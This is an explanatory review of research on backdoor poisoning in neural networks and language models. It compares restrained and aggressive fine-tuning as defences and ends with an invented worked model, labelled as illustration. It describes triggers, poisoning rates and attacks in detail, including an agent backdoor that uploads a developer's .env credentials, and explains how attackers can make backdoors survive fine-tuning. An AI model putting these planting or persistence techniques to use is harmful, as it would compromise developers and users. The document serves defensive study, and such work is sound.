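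In both text and images, the triggers that still work after moderate fitting tend to change a large part of the input. The inserted sentence is a weaker example because it leaves the rest of the review unchanged, but it is longer than a single word and is always the same.

### Whether the model learns the task or the trigger first

Li and colleagues found the opposite order of learning. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks, trained a small convolutional network on each version, and compared the average training loss on clean and poisoned images. For all nine attacks, the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean images, and for six of them the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. It fell faster with stronger attacks and higher poisoning rates.

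They attribute this to the difference in difficulty between the two tasks. A normal dataset contains some images that are hard to classify, so the model needs many epochs to fit them all. A trigger is a single clue that always leads to the same answer, so it is easier to learn. If models generally learn the trigger first, stopping early would be the worst choice for the defender, because the model would have a working backdoor but would have learned only part of the intended task.

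Their own defence, Anti-Backdoor Learning, depends on the trigger coming first. Early in training, the defender replaces the usual loss *ℓ* on each example with

sign(*ℓ* − *γ*) · *ℓ*

where *γ* is a threshold, set to 0.5. When the loss on an example drops below *γ*, the sign changes and training pushes the loss back up. This holds clean examples near the threshold, but the model learns the poisoned ones so quickly that their loss tends to escape below it. The defender marks the 1% of examples with the lowest loss as suspect. For the rest of training, the model learns the other examples normally and is pushed to get the suspect ones wrong, which breaks the link between the trigger and the attacker's class. Li and colleagues report that this left the ASR close to chance across ten attacks.

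An earlier study gave some evidence that networks learn clean examples before poisoned ones, since they were more accurate on clean examples early in training. Li and colleagues cite this study but argue that its finding held only for simple BadNets attacks.

Zhu and colleagues respond that the network in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* was not pretrained on ImageNet and that its learning rate was not low. A pretrained model has features for recognising ordinary objects, so it may learn the real task more easily than a network starting from random weights. In their VGG16 experiment with a low learning rate, the model learned mostly the real task in the first few epochs when the trigger was a patch. That supports their reply for one network and one kind of trigger, but the failure with Blended suggests that pretraining and a low learning rate don't always change the order in which the model learns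 the real task and the backdoor enough to help.

Experiments on pretrained language models don't settle the question in favour of moderate fitting either. In *Setting the Trap*, Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) froze RoBERTa and trained a small classifier on the output of one layer at a time, using SST-2 with 5% of the examples poisoned. The lower-layer classifiers quickly learned to recognise poisoned examples but did badly on clean ones. With a word trigger, those on layers 1 and 4 had overfitted the poisoned examples after 300 training steps. The researchers explain that lower layers mainly represent words, phrases and grammar, which is enough to spot a trigger, while judging a review requires the meaning that emerges in higher layers.

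This experiment has limited bearing on moderate fitting because the classifier on layer 1 could not use the higher layers, whereas a defender who tunes the whole model has features for the meaning of a review available from the start. But the experiment weakens the idea that pretraining helps only with the real task, since the pretrained lower layers also made the trigger easy to recognise.

Tang and colleagues used the finding to design a defence. They attach a small classifier, which they call a honeypot, to a low layer and let it learn the backdoor. The main classifier trains on the same data but gives little or no weight to examples that the honeypot fits much better than the main classifier does, which are mostly the poisoned ones. They discard the honeypot after training. They report that this lowered the ASR for difficult triggers, such as style and syntax, to 20%, compared with 60%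 for the best earlier defence.

In *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained BERT itself on poisoned reviews, which is closer to a defender's situation. BERT learned word and sentence triggers faster than the real task. The researchers relate this to the tendency of neural networks to learn smooth functions first, meaning functions whose output changes little as the input varies. A backdoor is very smooth in this sense, because every triggered text gets the same answer whatever else it contains.

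Their measurements may be consistent with both accounts. The model's error on the real task fell gradually, while its error on triggered texts fluctuated at first and then dropped quickly. There could therefore be a short period in which the model has begun to learn the task but not the trigger. Moderate fitting would work if the defender kept training within that period, but the results for the sentence trigger suggest the period can be too short for the model to learn the task fully.

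### Whether low-rank adapters keep poisoned data out

Wu and colleagues also tested LoRA, Adapter and Prefix-Tuning as standalone defences, with four triggers on four text datasets. Compared with BERT trained without a defence, LoRA lowered the ASR in 15 of the 16 cases and left it at 100% in the other. But the ASR was below 15% in only three cases. In one of those, the undefended model already had an ASR of 3.3%, and in another, LoRA lowered clean accuracy from 99.7% to 90.3%. The only useful success was against the word trigger on AG News, where LoRA lowered the ASR from 51.3% to 3.3% and accuracy by about three points.

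These tests concern the adapter methods more than the single global bottleneck, and their results are consistent with the finding of Zhu and colleagues that ordinary adapters are not enough. Wu and colleagues also object to the wider approach of reducing capacity, arguing that it requires carefully chosen settings for each attack and still fails against complex triggers.

Their own method, MuScleLoRA, makes two additions to LoRA. The first multiplies the numbers inside the adapter's bottleneck, in the second-to-last layer, by a range of fixed factors, which helps the model learn the less smooth function that the real task requires. The second uses a few dozen trusted clean examples to correct the direction of training. If *g* is the gradient from a batch of suspect data and *g*<sub>c</sub> the gradient from a batch of clean data, the defender computes

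*g*<sub>a</sub> = (|*g* · *g*<sub>c</sub>| / ‖*g*<sub>c</sub>‖²) *g*<sub>c</sub>

This vector points in the same direction as the clean gradient and is as long as the component of *g* in that direction. Each training step then uses (1 − *μ*)*g*<sub>a</sub> + *μg*, where *μ* starts at zero and increases during training, so the clean examples have the most influence at the beginning.

The table gives the ASR in per cent on SST-2 for BERT and for Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters:

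| Trigger | BERT, no defence | BERT, LoRA | BERT, MuScleLoRA | Llama 2, no defence | Llama 2, LoRA | Llama 2, MuScleLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 94.6 | 65.6 | 12.9 | 98.1 | 16.6 | 10.6 |
| Sentence | 99.9 | 96.2 | 19.0 | 100 | 93.5 | 13.9 |
| Syntax | 93.5 | 53.0 | 25.1 | 96.1 | 78.1 | 26.9 |
| Style | 77.2 | 57.2 | 33.2 | 98.6 | 93.9 | 39.0 |

On BERT, MuScleLoRA lowered clean accuracy by about three to five points. On Llama 2, the loss was less than two.

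LoRA's result for the sentence trigger on Llama 2 is the clearest counterexample to the idea that models learn the task before the trigger. Clean accuracy was only 59.4%, not far above chance for two classes, but the ASR was 93.5%, so the adapter had learned the trigger and very little of the task.

The clean examples seem to account for much of MuScleLoRA's success. Against the sentence trigger on AG News, LoRA alone left the attack success rate (ASR) at 100%, and adding only the fixed factors left it at 99.9%. Adding only the correction from clean examples lowered it to 4.1%. The same correction without an adapter left it at 100%, so the low rank also contributed. A defender without trusted examples could not apply the correction, which was the most important part of the method in this test.

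In theory, LoRA should resist backdoors better than full fine-tuning because its low-rank structure limits the patterns that training can easily fit. The same limit should make it more vulnerable to untargeted poisoning, where the attacker only wants to lower the model's accuracy. The BERT results agree with the backdoor prediction, but lowering the ASR from 99.9% to 96.2% makes no practical difference to a defender.

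Recent work gives little reason to rely on low rank alone to keep backdoors out. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that attackers can reliably plant backdoors in LoRA adapters by poisoning the training data. It studies adapters that people share online, where the attacker does the training and can choose settings that suit the backdoor. A defender would choose settings to keep it out, so the result doesn't rule out a more restrictive form of LoRA.

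A related experiment in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) used no trigger, but 5% of the training data was harmful questions with harmful answers. The ASR, here the share of harmful requests on which the attack succeeded, was 94–96% with ordinary LoRA. SaLoRA, which restricts the adapter's changes to protect the model's safety training, still reached 84% on a Llama model and 88% on a Qwen model. The adapters learned the behaviour from this small share of the data, but harmful questions may be easier to learn from than a rare trigger word because the model can already tell them apart from ordinary ones.

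All these experiments started from a model without a backdoor. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) found that when LoRA is trained on weights that already contain a backdoor, the ASR typically stays near 100%.

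## Restrained fine-tuning of a poisoned checkpoint

Moderate fitting starts from a clean model and works by keeping it close to its starting weights. A defender who trains a poisoned checkpoint just as gently ends up close to the attacker's weights, where the backdoor works. The backdoor survives such training in most experiments, although a few backdoors have proved fragile.

### Why small changes should leave a backdoor in place

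The argument rests on how far training can move the weights. Suppose the defender takes *T* steps of plain gradient descent at a learning rate *η*, and the gradient is never longer than *G*. Each step moves the weights by at most *ηG*, so

‖*w*<sub>*T*</sub> − *w*<sub>0</sub>‖ ≤ *ηTG*

where *w*<sub>0</sub> stands for the downloaded weights and *w*<sub>*T*</sub> for the final ones. If the loss on triggered inputs rises by at most *K* for each unit of distance from *w*<sub>0</sub>, the whole of the training can raise it by at most *KηTG*. Training for fewer epochs lowers *T*, and a lower learning rate lowers *η*. *G* also tends to be small when the model already fits the clean data, which is how Zhu, Wei and colleagues explained the failure of conventional fine-tuning. The Adam optimiser rescales its gradients, so the formula changes, but fewer and smaller steps still mean less movement.

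A backdoor can also weaken a great deal before the attack success rate (ASR) falls. Suppose a two-class model gives the attacker's answer odds of 10,000 to 1 on a triggered input. If training cuts the odds to 100 to 1, the model is still 99% confident in that answer and gives it every time. The ASR starts to drop only when the odds approach even.

LoRA adds another obstacle because it leaves the attacker's weights frozen. The adapter would have to learn from trigger-free data to cancel the trigger's effect, and removing the adapter later would restore the backdoor.

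Restrained fine-tuning may still remove some backdoors, because *K* may be large. Some backdoors depend on such a delicate balance of weights that a small change breaks them. One language-model backdoor disappeared after 500 steps of ordinary training on web text, and BadEncoder's backdoor mostly disappeared after one epoch at a learning rate of 0.0003. A defender who doesn't have the trigger can't tell whether a backdoor is fragile.

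### Adapters on poisoned language models

In *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA by training all the weights on poisoned data. They then retrained each model on clean film reviews from SST-2, either updating every weight or using one of four restricted methods.

The four methods were LoRA, prompt-tuning, P-tuning v1 and P-tuning v2. Prompt-tuning trains only a few vectors that the model processes along with the text. P-tuning v1 is similar but generates the vectors with a small extra network. P-tuning v2 adds trainable vectors inside the model's layers, so it has more parameters to train. The backdoor triggers were the rare word "mn", the sentence "I watched this 3D movie" and a grammatical structure.

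In the first set of experiments, the attacker did not have the user's dataset of film reviews and poisoned the model with reviews from IMDB instead. The table gives RoBERTa's clean accuracy followed by the ASR after retraining, both in per cent.

| Method | Rare word | Fixed sentence | Syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 95.4 / 13.8 | 95.6 / 9.4 | 95.4 / 58.5 |
| LoRA | 95.7 / 99.7 | 95.7 / 87.1 | 95.8 / 71.1 |
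| Prompt-tuning | 94.0 / 100 | 94.3 / 97.8 | 93.4 / 80.6 |
| P-tuning v1 | 94.0 / 100 | 94.7 / 98.6 | 94.0 / 72.7 |
| P-tuning v2 | 94.7 / 43.8 | 95.4 / 66.3 | 94.5 / 66.4 |

Full fine-tuning removed most of the word and sentence backdoors, while LoRA left them almost intact at the same clean accuracy, so a user comparing the two by accuracy would have had no reason to avoid LoRA. On LLaMA with the word trigger, LoRA had higher accuracy than full fine-tuning (95.9% versus 92.2%), but its attack success rate was 100%, compared with 33.7% for full fine-tuning.

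P-tuning v2 did better than P-tuning v1 on RoBERTa, with an average ASR of 58.8% compared with 90.4%. Zhao, Gan and colleagues attribute this to v2's larger number of trainable parameters. On BERT, both averages were above 90% and only about four points apart.

Full fine-tuning did not reliably remove the backdoors. On BERT, all three still had an attack success rate (ASR) between 68% and 78% afterward. When the attacker had the same dataset as the user, the ASR across the nine combinations of model and trigger ranged from 27.5% to 99.7% after full fine-tuning and was at least 97.9% after LoRA fine-tuning.

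The comparison is between whole training recipes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the number of trainable weights. Zhao, Gan and colleagues found that the learning rate was the only adapter setting that noticeably affected the ASR, so a different rate might have narrowed the gap. They also give no ASR for unpoisoned models, which matters most for the syntax trigger, because rewriting a review can make a clean model misclassify it too. For the rare-word trigger, the gap between 13.8% and 99.7% is too large for either problem to explain easily.

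Their remedy, the Poisoned Sample Identification Module (PSIM), leaves the backdoor in the weights and filters the inputs. The defender makes a second copy of the poisoned model and trains it with P-tuning v1 on clean training texts that have been given random labels. Because the labels are random, the copy's confidence on ordinary texts falls to near 50% when there are two classes. This restrained training barely changes the backdoor, so the copy's confidence stays high on texts that contain the trigger. The defender rejects any text on which the copy's confidence exceeds 70% and passes the rest to the working model.

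On RoBERTa, PSIM cut the ASR of the word and sentence triggers to below 0.3% with almost no loss of accuracy. It did less well on LLaMA, where the syntax trigger still succeeded in 20% to 50% of cases, depending on the tuning method, and on BERT, where the filter lowered accuracy by about six points against the sentence trigger. PSIM detects triggers, and it works because restrained tuning fails to remove the backdoor, so anyone who uses the same weights without the filter has no protection.

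### Agents and search tools after benign training

Newer experiments with much larger models and longer training show that backdoors can outlast a developer's normal work on a model. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied software-engineering agents, language models that read code, run commands and edit files to fix bugs. A comment in the code triggered the backdoor, which made the agent upload a file called ".env", where developers often keep passwords and keys, to the attacker's server.

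The attacker planted the backdoor with 1,000 training updates. The developer then trained the model for 3,000 updates on 5,000 records of agents successfully fixing bugs, at the attacker's initial learning rate of 0.00005. This was ordinary training of all the weights rather than restrained training. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 8% in the model with 3 billion parameters, 20% in the one with 7 billion and 7% in the one with 30 billion.

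A low ASR is less reassuring for an agent than for a classifier, because a single success can leak the credentials. If attempts were independent, an attacker who exposed an agent with a 7% ASR to ten triggers would succeed at least once about half the time.

More training on the same records hardly helped. After another 3,100 updates, the ASR of the seven-billion-parameter model fell only from 20% to 17%, and it stayed at 16% during a further 800. When the researchers switched to 4,871 records that the model had not seen, the ASR reached 2% after 3,100 updates. This is consistent with the idea that a model learns little from data it already fits, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because the new records came from failed attempts to fix bugs and this run was also longer. The researchers did not check whether the model could still fix bugs as well afterwards.

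The developer's second stage was reinforcement learning, in which the agent is rewarded for solving tasks. This stage was far gentler, with 150 updates at a learning rate of 0.0000005, a hundredth of the first stage's rate. Afterwards, the ASR was 7%, 20% and 8% in the three models, almost the same as before. The seven-billion-parameter model went from solving 6.7% of test problems to 9.0%, so its developer would have seen only an improvement.

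In another test, with the trigger at the earliest possible point of the conversation, reinforcement learning raised the largest model's ASR from 6% to 12%. Zhan and colleagues don't know why, or whether the rise would recur. The test had 100 cases, so the rise represents six more successful attacks.

Survival also varied with the training data. An earlier version of the experiment divided the data differently, with some overlap between the attacker's and developer's sets. In that version, the first training stage left an ASR of 40% in the seven-billion-parameter model and 49% in the smallest, compared with 20% and 8% in the main experiment. A developer therefore can't assume that 3,000 updates will reduce a backdoor to any particular level. The attacker in these experiments also made no special effort to help the backdoor survive, and attackers can prepare a backdoor to survive more of the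 benign training.

The largest poisoned model would probably have raised suspicion for another reason. It solved only 6.7% of the test problems, while the clean original solved 33.7%.

Benign training had even less effect on a poisoned retriever, the part of a question-answering system that chooses which documents the language model reads. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) planted a backdoor that made the retriever favour irrelevant passages when a question contained the word "author". They scored the system's answers by their overlap with the correct ones, so a low score on triggered questions means the backdoor is working.

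On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require evidence from several documents, the model scored 54.0 without the trigger and 25.6 with it. Five epochs of training on 27,500 clean examples raised the score without the trigger to 55.5 but left the score with it almost unchanged at 25.5. Removing the 30% of weights with the smallest values before the clean training made no real difference, and training for up to 30 epochs did not reliably help. The trigger, "Author", is an ordinary word that probably occurs in some of the clean questions, so rarity doesn't explain this result, though it might for the trigger "mn".

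Xu and colleagues also tried planting a second backdoor and then unlearning it, much as Bouger and colleagues proposed. In a check on 512 training examples, unlearning removed the defender's backdoor completely, but the attacker's backdoor kept working and the triggered scores were no better than before. The method came from image classification, and a version designed for retrievers might do better.

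Masked diffusion language models fill in many words at once instead of writing from left to right. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two studies that attacked these models also found that clean fine-tuning left the backdoor intact.

### What restraint protects

The best argument for gentle fine-tuning is that it rarely harms the model and needs little data. In the *Fine-mixing* experiments, ordinary fine-tuning on 64 clean examples lowered the average accuracy of poisoned BERT models by less than one point on each of three sentiment datasets. Riaño and colleagues' walking controller also kept nearly all of its score after gentle fine-tuning, but not after fine-tuning at a high learning rate.

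Many suspect checkpoints are probably clean. A user with a clean checkpoint and a few dozen examples loses almost nothing by fine-tuning with restraint, and could lose a lot by training aggressively. But the poisoned BERT models in those experiments also kept their backdoors.

In 2023, Biru Zhu, lead author on the moderate-fitting study, and colleagues proposed a different approach for checkpoints that might already be poisoned. Their method, RECIPE, is the continued pretraining that weakened the POR-1 backdoor in BERT. It is designed to make a model forget a backdoor it already contains, whereas moderate fitting tries to stop a model from learning a new one.

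### Staying close to weights the defender trusts

Restraint makes more sense if the defender has clean weights to stay close to, such as the official BERT that the attacker started from. The defender wants to combine the two models because training the official one on a few dozen examples gives a poor classifier, while the suspect one is a good classifier with a backdoor.

In Fine-mixing, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues do this at random. If *w*<sup>Pre</sup> is the official weights and *w*<sup>B</sup> the suspect ones, the mixed weights are

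*w*<sup>Mix</sup> = *w*<sup>Pre</sup> ⊙ (1 − *m*) + *w*<sup>B</sup> ⊙ *m*

Here *m* is a list with a zero or a one for each weight, and ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry. Weights with a one keep their suspect values, and the rest return to their official values. The share of ones is the reserve ratio *ρ*. The defender then fine-tunes the mixture on the clean examples. Embedding Purification handles the word-embedding table separately.

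The defender chooses *ρ* by clean accuracy alone. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues set a minimum accuracy for each task, about two or three points below that of a clean model trained on the full dataset, and raised *ρ* from zero until the tuned mixture reached it. Fine-mixing thus starts with the trusted model and adds only as much of the suspect one as the task requires, whereas other purification methods start with the attacker's model and try to remove the backdoor. In one test on SST-2, the best *ρ* was about 0.2, so four-fifths of the weights outside the embedding table returned to their official values.

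The table gives average results, in per cent, over seven attacks with 64 clean examples. Each entry shows clean accuracy followed by ASR, except in the last column, which gives only the accuracy of the official BERT tuned on those 64 examples.

| Dataset | No defence | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-mixing | Official BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.7 / 100 | 91.4 / 100 | 89.5 / 16.6 | 76.1 |
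| IMDB | 93.3 / 100 | 92.6 / 100 | 91.6 / 17.9 | 69.5 |
| Amazon reviews | 95.5 / 100 | 94.7 / 100 | 93.6 / 12.0 | 82.6 |

On average, Fine-mixing lost about two points of accuracy and removed most of the backdoor. Some of the remaining attack success rate (ASR) comes from ordinary classification errors. The method clearly failed in at least one case, where a word trigger on IMDB kept an ASR of 66.2%.

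Both mixing and fine-tuning were necessary. Mixing alone reduced the backdoor but badly damaged accuracy. Choosing which weights to keep by how far they had moved from the official values, instead of at random, left a higher attack success rate (ASR). It was also easier to evade. When the attacker limited how far the trigger word's embedding could move, selective mixing left an ASR of 59.5% on SST-2, compared with 21.9% for random mixing.

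Tasks that compare two sentences were much harder. On QQP, where the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing, the researchers accepted a loss of about ten points of accuracy, and one backdoor triggered by a sentence still had an ASR of 88.7%. With 512 clean examples instead of 64, the ASR fell to 37.8%. In a similar case on QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, the ASR stayed above 70% for every value of *ρ*. On the easier SST-2 task, some mixtures of the official and suspect weights had high accuracy and a weak backdoor. The researchers suggest that such mixtures may not exist in the hard cases, where any mixture accurate enough to use would also have the backdoor.

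Random mixing also discards good weights along with bad ones. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Theory as a Scalpel*, tried to reset only the suspicious ones. Their method, Fine-purifying, compares how far each weight moved during the attacker's training with how far it should have moved if the data had been clean. For weight *i*, the defender computes

*r*<sub>*i*</sub> = *δ*<sub>*i*</sub>² / *H*<sub>*i*</sub>

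where *δ*<sub>*i*</sub> is the difference between the suspect and reference values, and *H*<sub>*i*</sub> is the curvature of the loss on clean data, which the defender estimates from squared gradients. A theory that treats training as a random drift predicts that squared movement is proportional to curvature. A weight that moved a long way despite low curvature on clean data probably moved for another reason, such as fitting the trigger.

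The defender turns this number into a probability *p*<sub>*i*</sub> that the weight is clean, and keeps that fraction of its change:

*w*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>Pur</sup> = *w*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>Init</sup> + *p*<sub>*i*</sub>*δ*<sub>*i*</sub>, with *p*<sub>*i*</sub> = *ℓ*<sub>*i*</sub> / (*ℓ*<sub>*i*</sub> + 1)

*ℓ*<sub>*i*</sub> = (*ρ* / (1 − *ρ*)) · √(*k*<sub>P</sub> / *k*<sub>C</sub>) · exp(−(*r*<sub>*i*</sub> / 2)(1/*k*<sub>C</sub> − 1/*k*<sub>P</sub>))

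Here *w*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>Init</sup> is the reference value, *ρ* is the share of weights the defender assumes to be clean, and *k*<sub>C</sub> and *k*<sub>P</sub> are the averages of *r* among clean and poisoned weights. The defender estimates these averages by ranking the weights by *r* and splitting the list according to *ρ*.

For example, if two weights both moved by 0.02 and have curvatures of 0.04 and 0.0001, their *r* values are 0.01 and 4, respectively. With *ρ* = 0.5, *k*<sub>C</sub> = 0.02 and *k*<sub>P</sub> = 2, the method keeps about 89% of the first weight's change and practically none of the second's.

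The researchers tested Fine-purifying on BERT and RoBERTa, using word and sentence triggers on four datasets. The defender had only eight clean examples per class and 100 training steps. On average, Fine-purifying cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 98.8% to 23.6% and lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2%. Fine-mixing left an ASR of 36.5% at an accuracy of 85.6%, and ordinary fine-tuning left an ASR of about 98%. Most of the accuracy loss came from the two sentence-pair datasets, where the researchers again allowed a drop of about ten points. On AG News, accuracy after Fine-purifying was about 91%.

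Both parts of *r* mattered. Ranking the weights by movement alone left an ASR of 38.1%, no better than random mixing, and ranking them by curvature alone left an ASR of 63.3%.

Both methods need a clean reference. Having the exact version the attacker started from matters less, at least for BERT. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues replaced the original weights with related models that other people had trained further on legal or financial text, the average ASR after Fine-purifying fell from 28.8% to 26.5% on BERT but rose from 18.4% to 27.0% on RoBERTa. If the reference contains the backdoor, resetting a weight to its reference value restores the backdoor, and the researchers acknowledge that their method can't help in that case. A defender has the same problem when the attacker is the only publisher of the pretrained model, because there is no clean version to use as the reference.

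## Why the two prescriptions seem to contradict each other

Most of the evidence for aggressive fine-tuning comes from cases with a poisoned checkpoint and clean data, while most of the evidence for restrained fine-tuning comes from cases with a clean checkpoint and poisoned data. Extra training helps in the first case because clean examples can weaken a backdoor, and it hurts in the second because poisoned examples strengthen it. The two prescriptions therefore conflict only when a defender can trust neither the weights nor the data.

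### Four combinations of weights and data

If both the pretrained model and the fine-tuning data are clean, there is no backdoor to remove or avoid, and harsh training only hurts performance. The unpoisoned BERT of Kurita and colleagues, for example, lost two points of accuracy at a higher learning rate. Even ordinary fine-tuning can hurt performance. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 unpoisoned examples, and its score on an easy set of science questions fell from 95% to 50%. A copy trained with 100 poisoned examples among the 1,000 scored 75%. Without the clean control, that copy's loss could easily have been blamed on the poison. The researchers attribute part of the loss to the test's multiple-choice format, which their training examples lacked.

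If the weights are poisoned and the data are clean, the defender should fine-tune aggressively. Sha and colleagues tested this with high learning rates, and Min and colleagues tested it with a new head and shifted features. The adapter experiments on poisoned language models showed that gentler training can leave much of a backdoor in place.

If the weights are clean and the data are poisoned, the defender should train gently, as Zhu and colleagues showed with moderate fitting. Souly and colleagues found the same tendency when they used OpenAI's commercial service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 questions and answers, some of them poisoned to make the model answer in German. At the highest learning rate, 20 poisoned examples were enough for an attack success rate above 80%. At a learning rate 16 times lower, it took 90 examples. Gentler training therefore made the attack harder, but an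 attacker could still succeed by poisoning 9% of the data instead of 2%.

If the pretrained weights and the fine-tuning data are both suspect, aggressive fine-tuning teaches the model any backdoor in the data, and restrained fine-tuning keeps any backdoor already in the weights.

### A worked example

The following model is this reference's own illustration, with numbers invented to show how both pieces of advice can be right. The numbers don't predict the ASR of any real model.

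Let *b* be the strength of the link between the trigger and the attacker's answer, from 0 (no backdoor) to 1 (a perfect one). Let *t* be the learning rate times the number of steps, *p* the poisoning rate of the data the defender trains on, and *e* the pull of clean training on the link. The link changes as

d*b*/d*t* = *p*(1 − *b*) − *eb*

Poisoned examples close the gap between *b* and 1, and clean examples shrink *b* in proportion to its size. Meanwhile, the model learns the real task, whose weight is 1 − exp(−*t*). If the link starts at *b*₀, the solution is

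*b*(*t*) = *b*<sub>∞</sub> + (*b*₀ − *b*<sub>∞</sub>) exp(−(*p* + *e*)*t*), where *b*<sub>∞</sub> = *p* / (*p* + *e*)

This example uses *e* = 0.05, with *p* = 0.05 for poisoned data and 0 for clean data. The model has learned 95% of the task at *t* = 3 and practically all of it at *t* = 60.

| Weights | Data | *b* at *t* = 3 | *b* at *t* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 0 | 0 |
| Poisoned | Clean | 0.86 | 0.05 |
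| Clean | Poisoned | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Poisoned | Poisoned | 0.87 | 0.50 |

Stopping at *t* = 3 is the right choice when only the data is poisoned and a poor one when only the weights are poisoned. The reverse is true of stopping at *t* = 60. When both are poisoned, the link settles at 0.50 whatever its starting value, because learning and forgetting balance there.

Restraint works in this example only because the model learns the task much faster than the trigger. That assumption comes from moderate fitting, and the evidence for it is mixed. If the trigger were 20 times easier to learn, making the learning term 20*p*(1 − *b*), clean weights trained on poisoned data would reach a link of 0.91 by *t* = 3. The sentence trigger was closer to this case, since RoBERTa learned it before it had finished learning to classify reviews.

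The example also leaves out damage to task performance. Its task weight only rises, so training to *t* = 60 appears harmless. Real models can lose a lot of accuracy under harsh training, as the walking controller of Riaño and colleagues did.

### What determines the pull of clean training

The constant *e* can be connected to the first-order expansion that Kurita and colleagues used to design their attack. Suppose *b* is the probability that the model gives the attacker's answer to a triggered input, so the backdoor loss is *L*<sub>P</sub> = −ln *b*. A clean training step at learning rate *η* changes *b* by −*ηeb* in the example, which raises *L*<sub>P</sub> by about *ηe*. According to the expansion, the same step changes *L*<sub>P</sub> by

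−*η*∇*L*<sub>P</sub> · ∇*L*<sub>C</sub>

where *L*<sub>C</sub> is the loss on clean data. The two expressions agree if

*e* = −∇*L*<sub>P</sub> · ∇*L*<sub>C</sub>

So *e* is positive when the two gradients point against each other. When they are at right angles, *e* is zero and *b* stays at 1 however long the clean training lasts. This is the case for the embedding row of a rare trigger word that never occurs in the tuning data, considering that row alone.

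If *e* is negative, clean training strengthens the backdoor. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) argues that an attacker can choose a trigger whose gradients align with those of the clean task, so that fine-tuning on clean data also keeps the backdoor loss low. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes a backdoor in an image encoder that stays dormant until the victim adapts the encoder to a task. The example can't represent this dormant backdoor, because a link that starts at zero stays at zero under clean training.

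The inner product depends on the clean data as well as the backdoor. Souly and colleagues planted the switch to German in Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters. Continued training on ordinary text weakened the backdoor only slowly over more than 1,700 steps. Training on German questions with English answers, none of which contained the trigger, brought the ASR almost to zero in about 250 steps. These examples directly trained the model against the switch to German, so a defender who doesn't know what the backdoor does can't choose them on purpose. The comparison is also loose because the two kinds of training used different settings.

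Assuming a constant *e* overstates how much clean training weakens the link, because ∇*L*<sub>C</sub> and *e* both shrink as the model fits the clean data. If the pull in the example fell as fast as the model learned the task, from 0.05 to 0.05 exp(−*t*), clean training could never bring the link below exp(−0.05), or about 0.95. This fits the tiny gradients that Zhu, Wei and colleagues measured when they fine-tuned an already trained classifier.

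Several aggressive methods can be understood as restoring that gradient. Replacing the head with a random one makes the model misclassify clean images again, and FT-SAM has a similar effect by perturbing the weights.

A high learning rate works differently, through the part of the expansion that the first-order formula drops. An attacker usually trains until the backdoor works almost perfectly, which leaves ∇*L*<sub>P</sub> close to zero. The next term in the expansion is then the larger one:

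½*η*² ∇*L*<sub>C</sub>ᵀ *H*<sub>P</sub> ∇*L*<sub>C</sub>

Here *H*<sub>P</sub> is the matrix of second derivatives of the backdoor loss, which measures how sharply that loss curves. Near the bottom of the loss, the term containing *H*<sub>P</sub> can't be negative, so a step of any size on clean data tends to raise the backdoor loss a little. The term's size at each step is proportional to the square of the learning rate, so ten times the learning rate for a tenth of the steps gives the same *t* but ten times as much of this forgetting, provided the gradients stay similar.

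That is a reason to prefer a few large steps to many small ones on a poisoned checkpoint, and it means *t* alone doesn't describe aggressive training. But the expansion is inaccurate at learning rates as high as 0.1, and large steps also raise the loss on clean data.

### The two effects of the poisoning rate

A high poisoning rate tends to help a defender who purifies a checkpoint and hurt one who trains on poisoned data:

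| | Poisoned weights, clean data | Clean weights, poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| Training set the rate describes | The attacker's | The defender's |
| Low rate | Hard to erase, because triggered inputs mix with the target class | Easy to keep out with gentle training |
| High rate | Often easy to erase | Hard to keep out |

In the example, *p* is the defender's own poisoning rate. At *t* = 3, clean weights reach a link of 0.03 if *p* is 0.01, and 0.42 if it is 0.2. The attacker's rate is not in the equation, but a low one can reduce *e* by entangling the features. If entanglement lowered *e* from 0.05 to 0.005, poisoned weights would keep a link of 0.74 after clean training to *t* = 60, instead of 0.05. Representing entanglement as a smaller *e* is crude, because the example has no features that could move apart.

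An attacker who supplies both the checkpoint and the dataset can choose each rate separately, and would poison lightly when training the checkpoint and heavily in the dataset. With *e* at 0.005 and *p* at 0.2, the link would settle at 0.98.

The number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests, and varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly changed with the amount of clean data. The poisoning-rate experiments on moderate fitting can't separate the two effects, because in a dataset of fixed size the number and share of poisoned examples rise together.

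The example can reproduce this result only if forgetting is slow. With *e* at zero, the link in clean weights trained on poisoned data reaches 1 − exp(−*pt*), and *pt* is proportional to the number of poisoned examples. With *e* at 0.05, dilution would help a lot. If *pt* stayed at 1, the link would reach 0.52 for *p* = 0.1 but only 0.02 for *p* = 0.001. The experiments look much more like slow forgetting, so a defender shouldn't expect to offset poisoned examples by adding clean ones. Some forgetting did occur, since a long run on harmless data after the poisoning brought the ASR close to zero, but that took about 100,000 examples.

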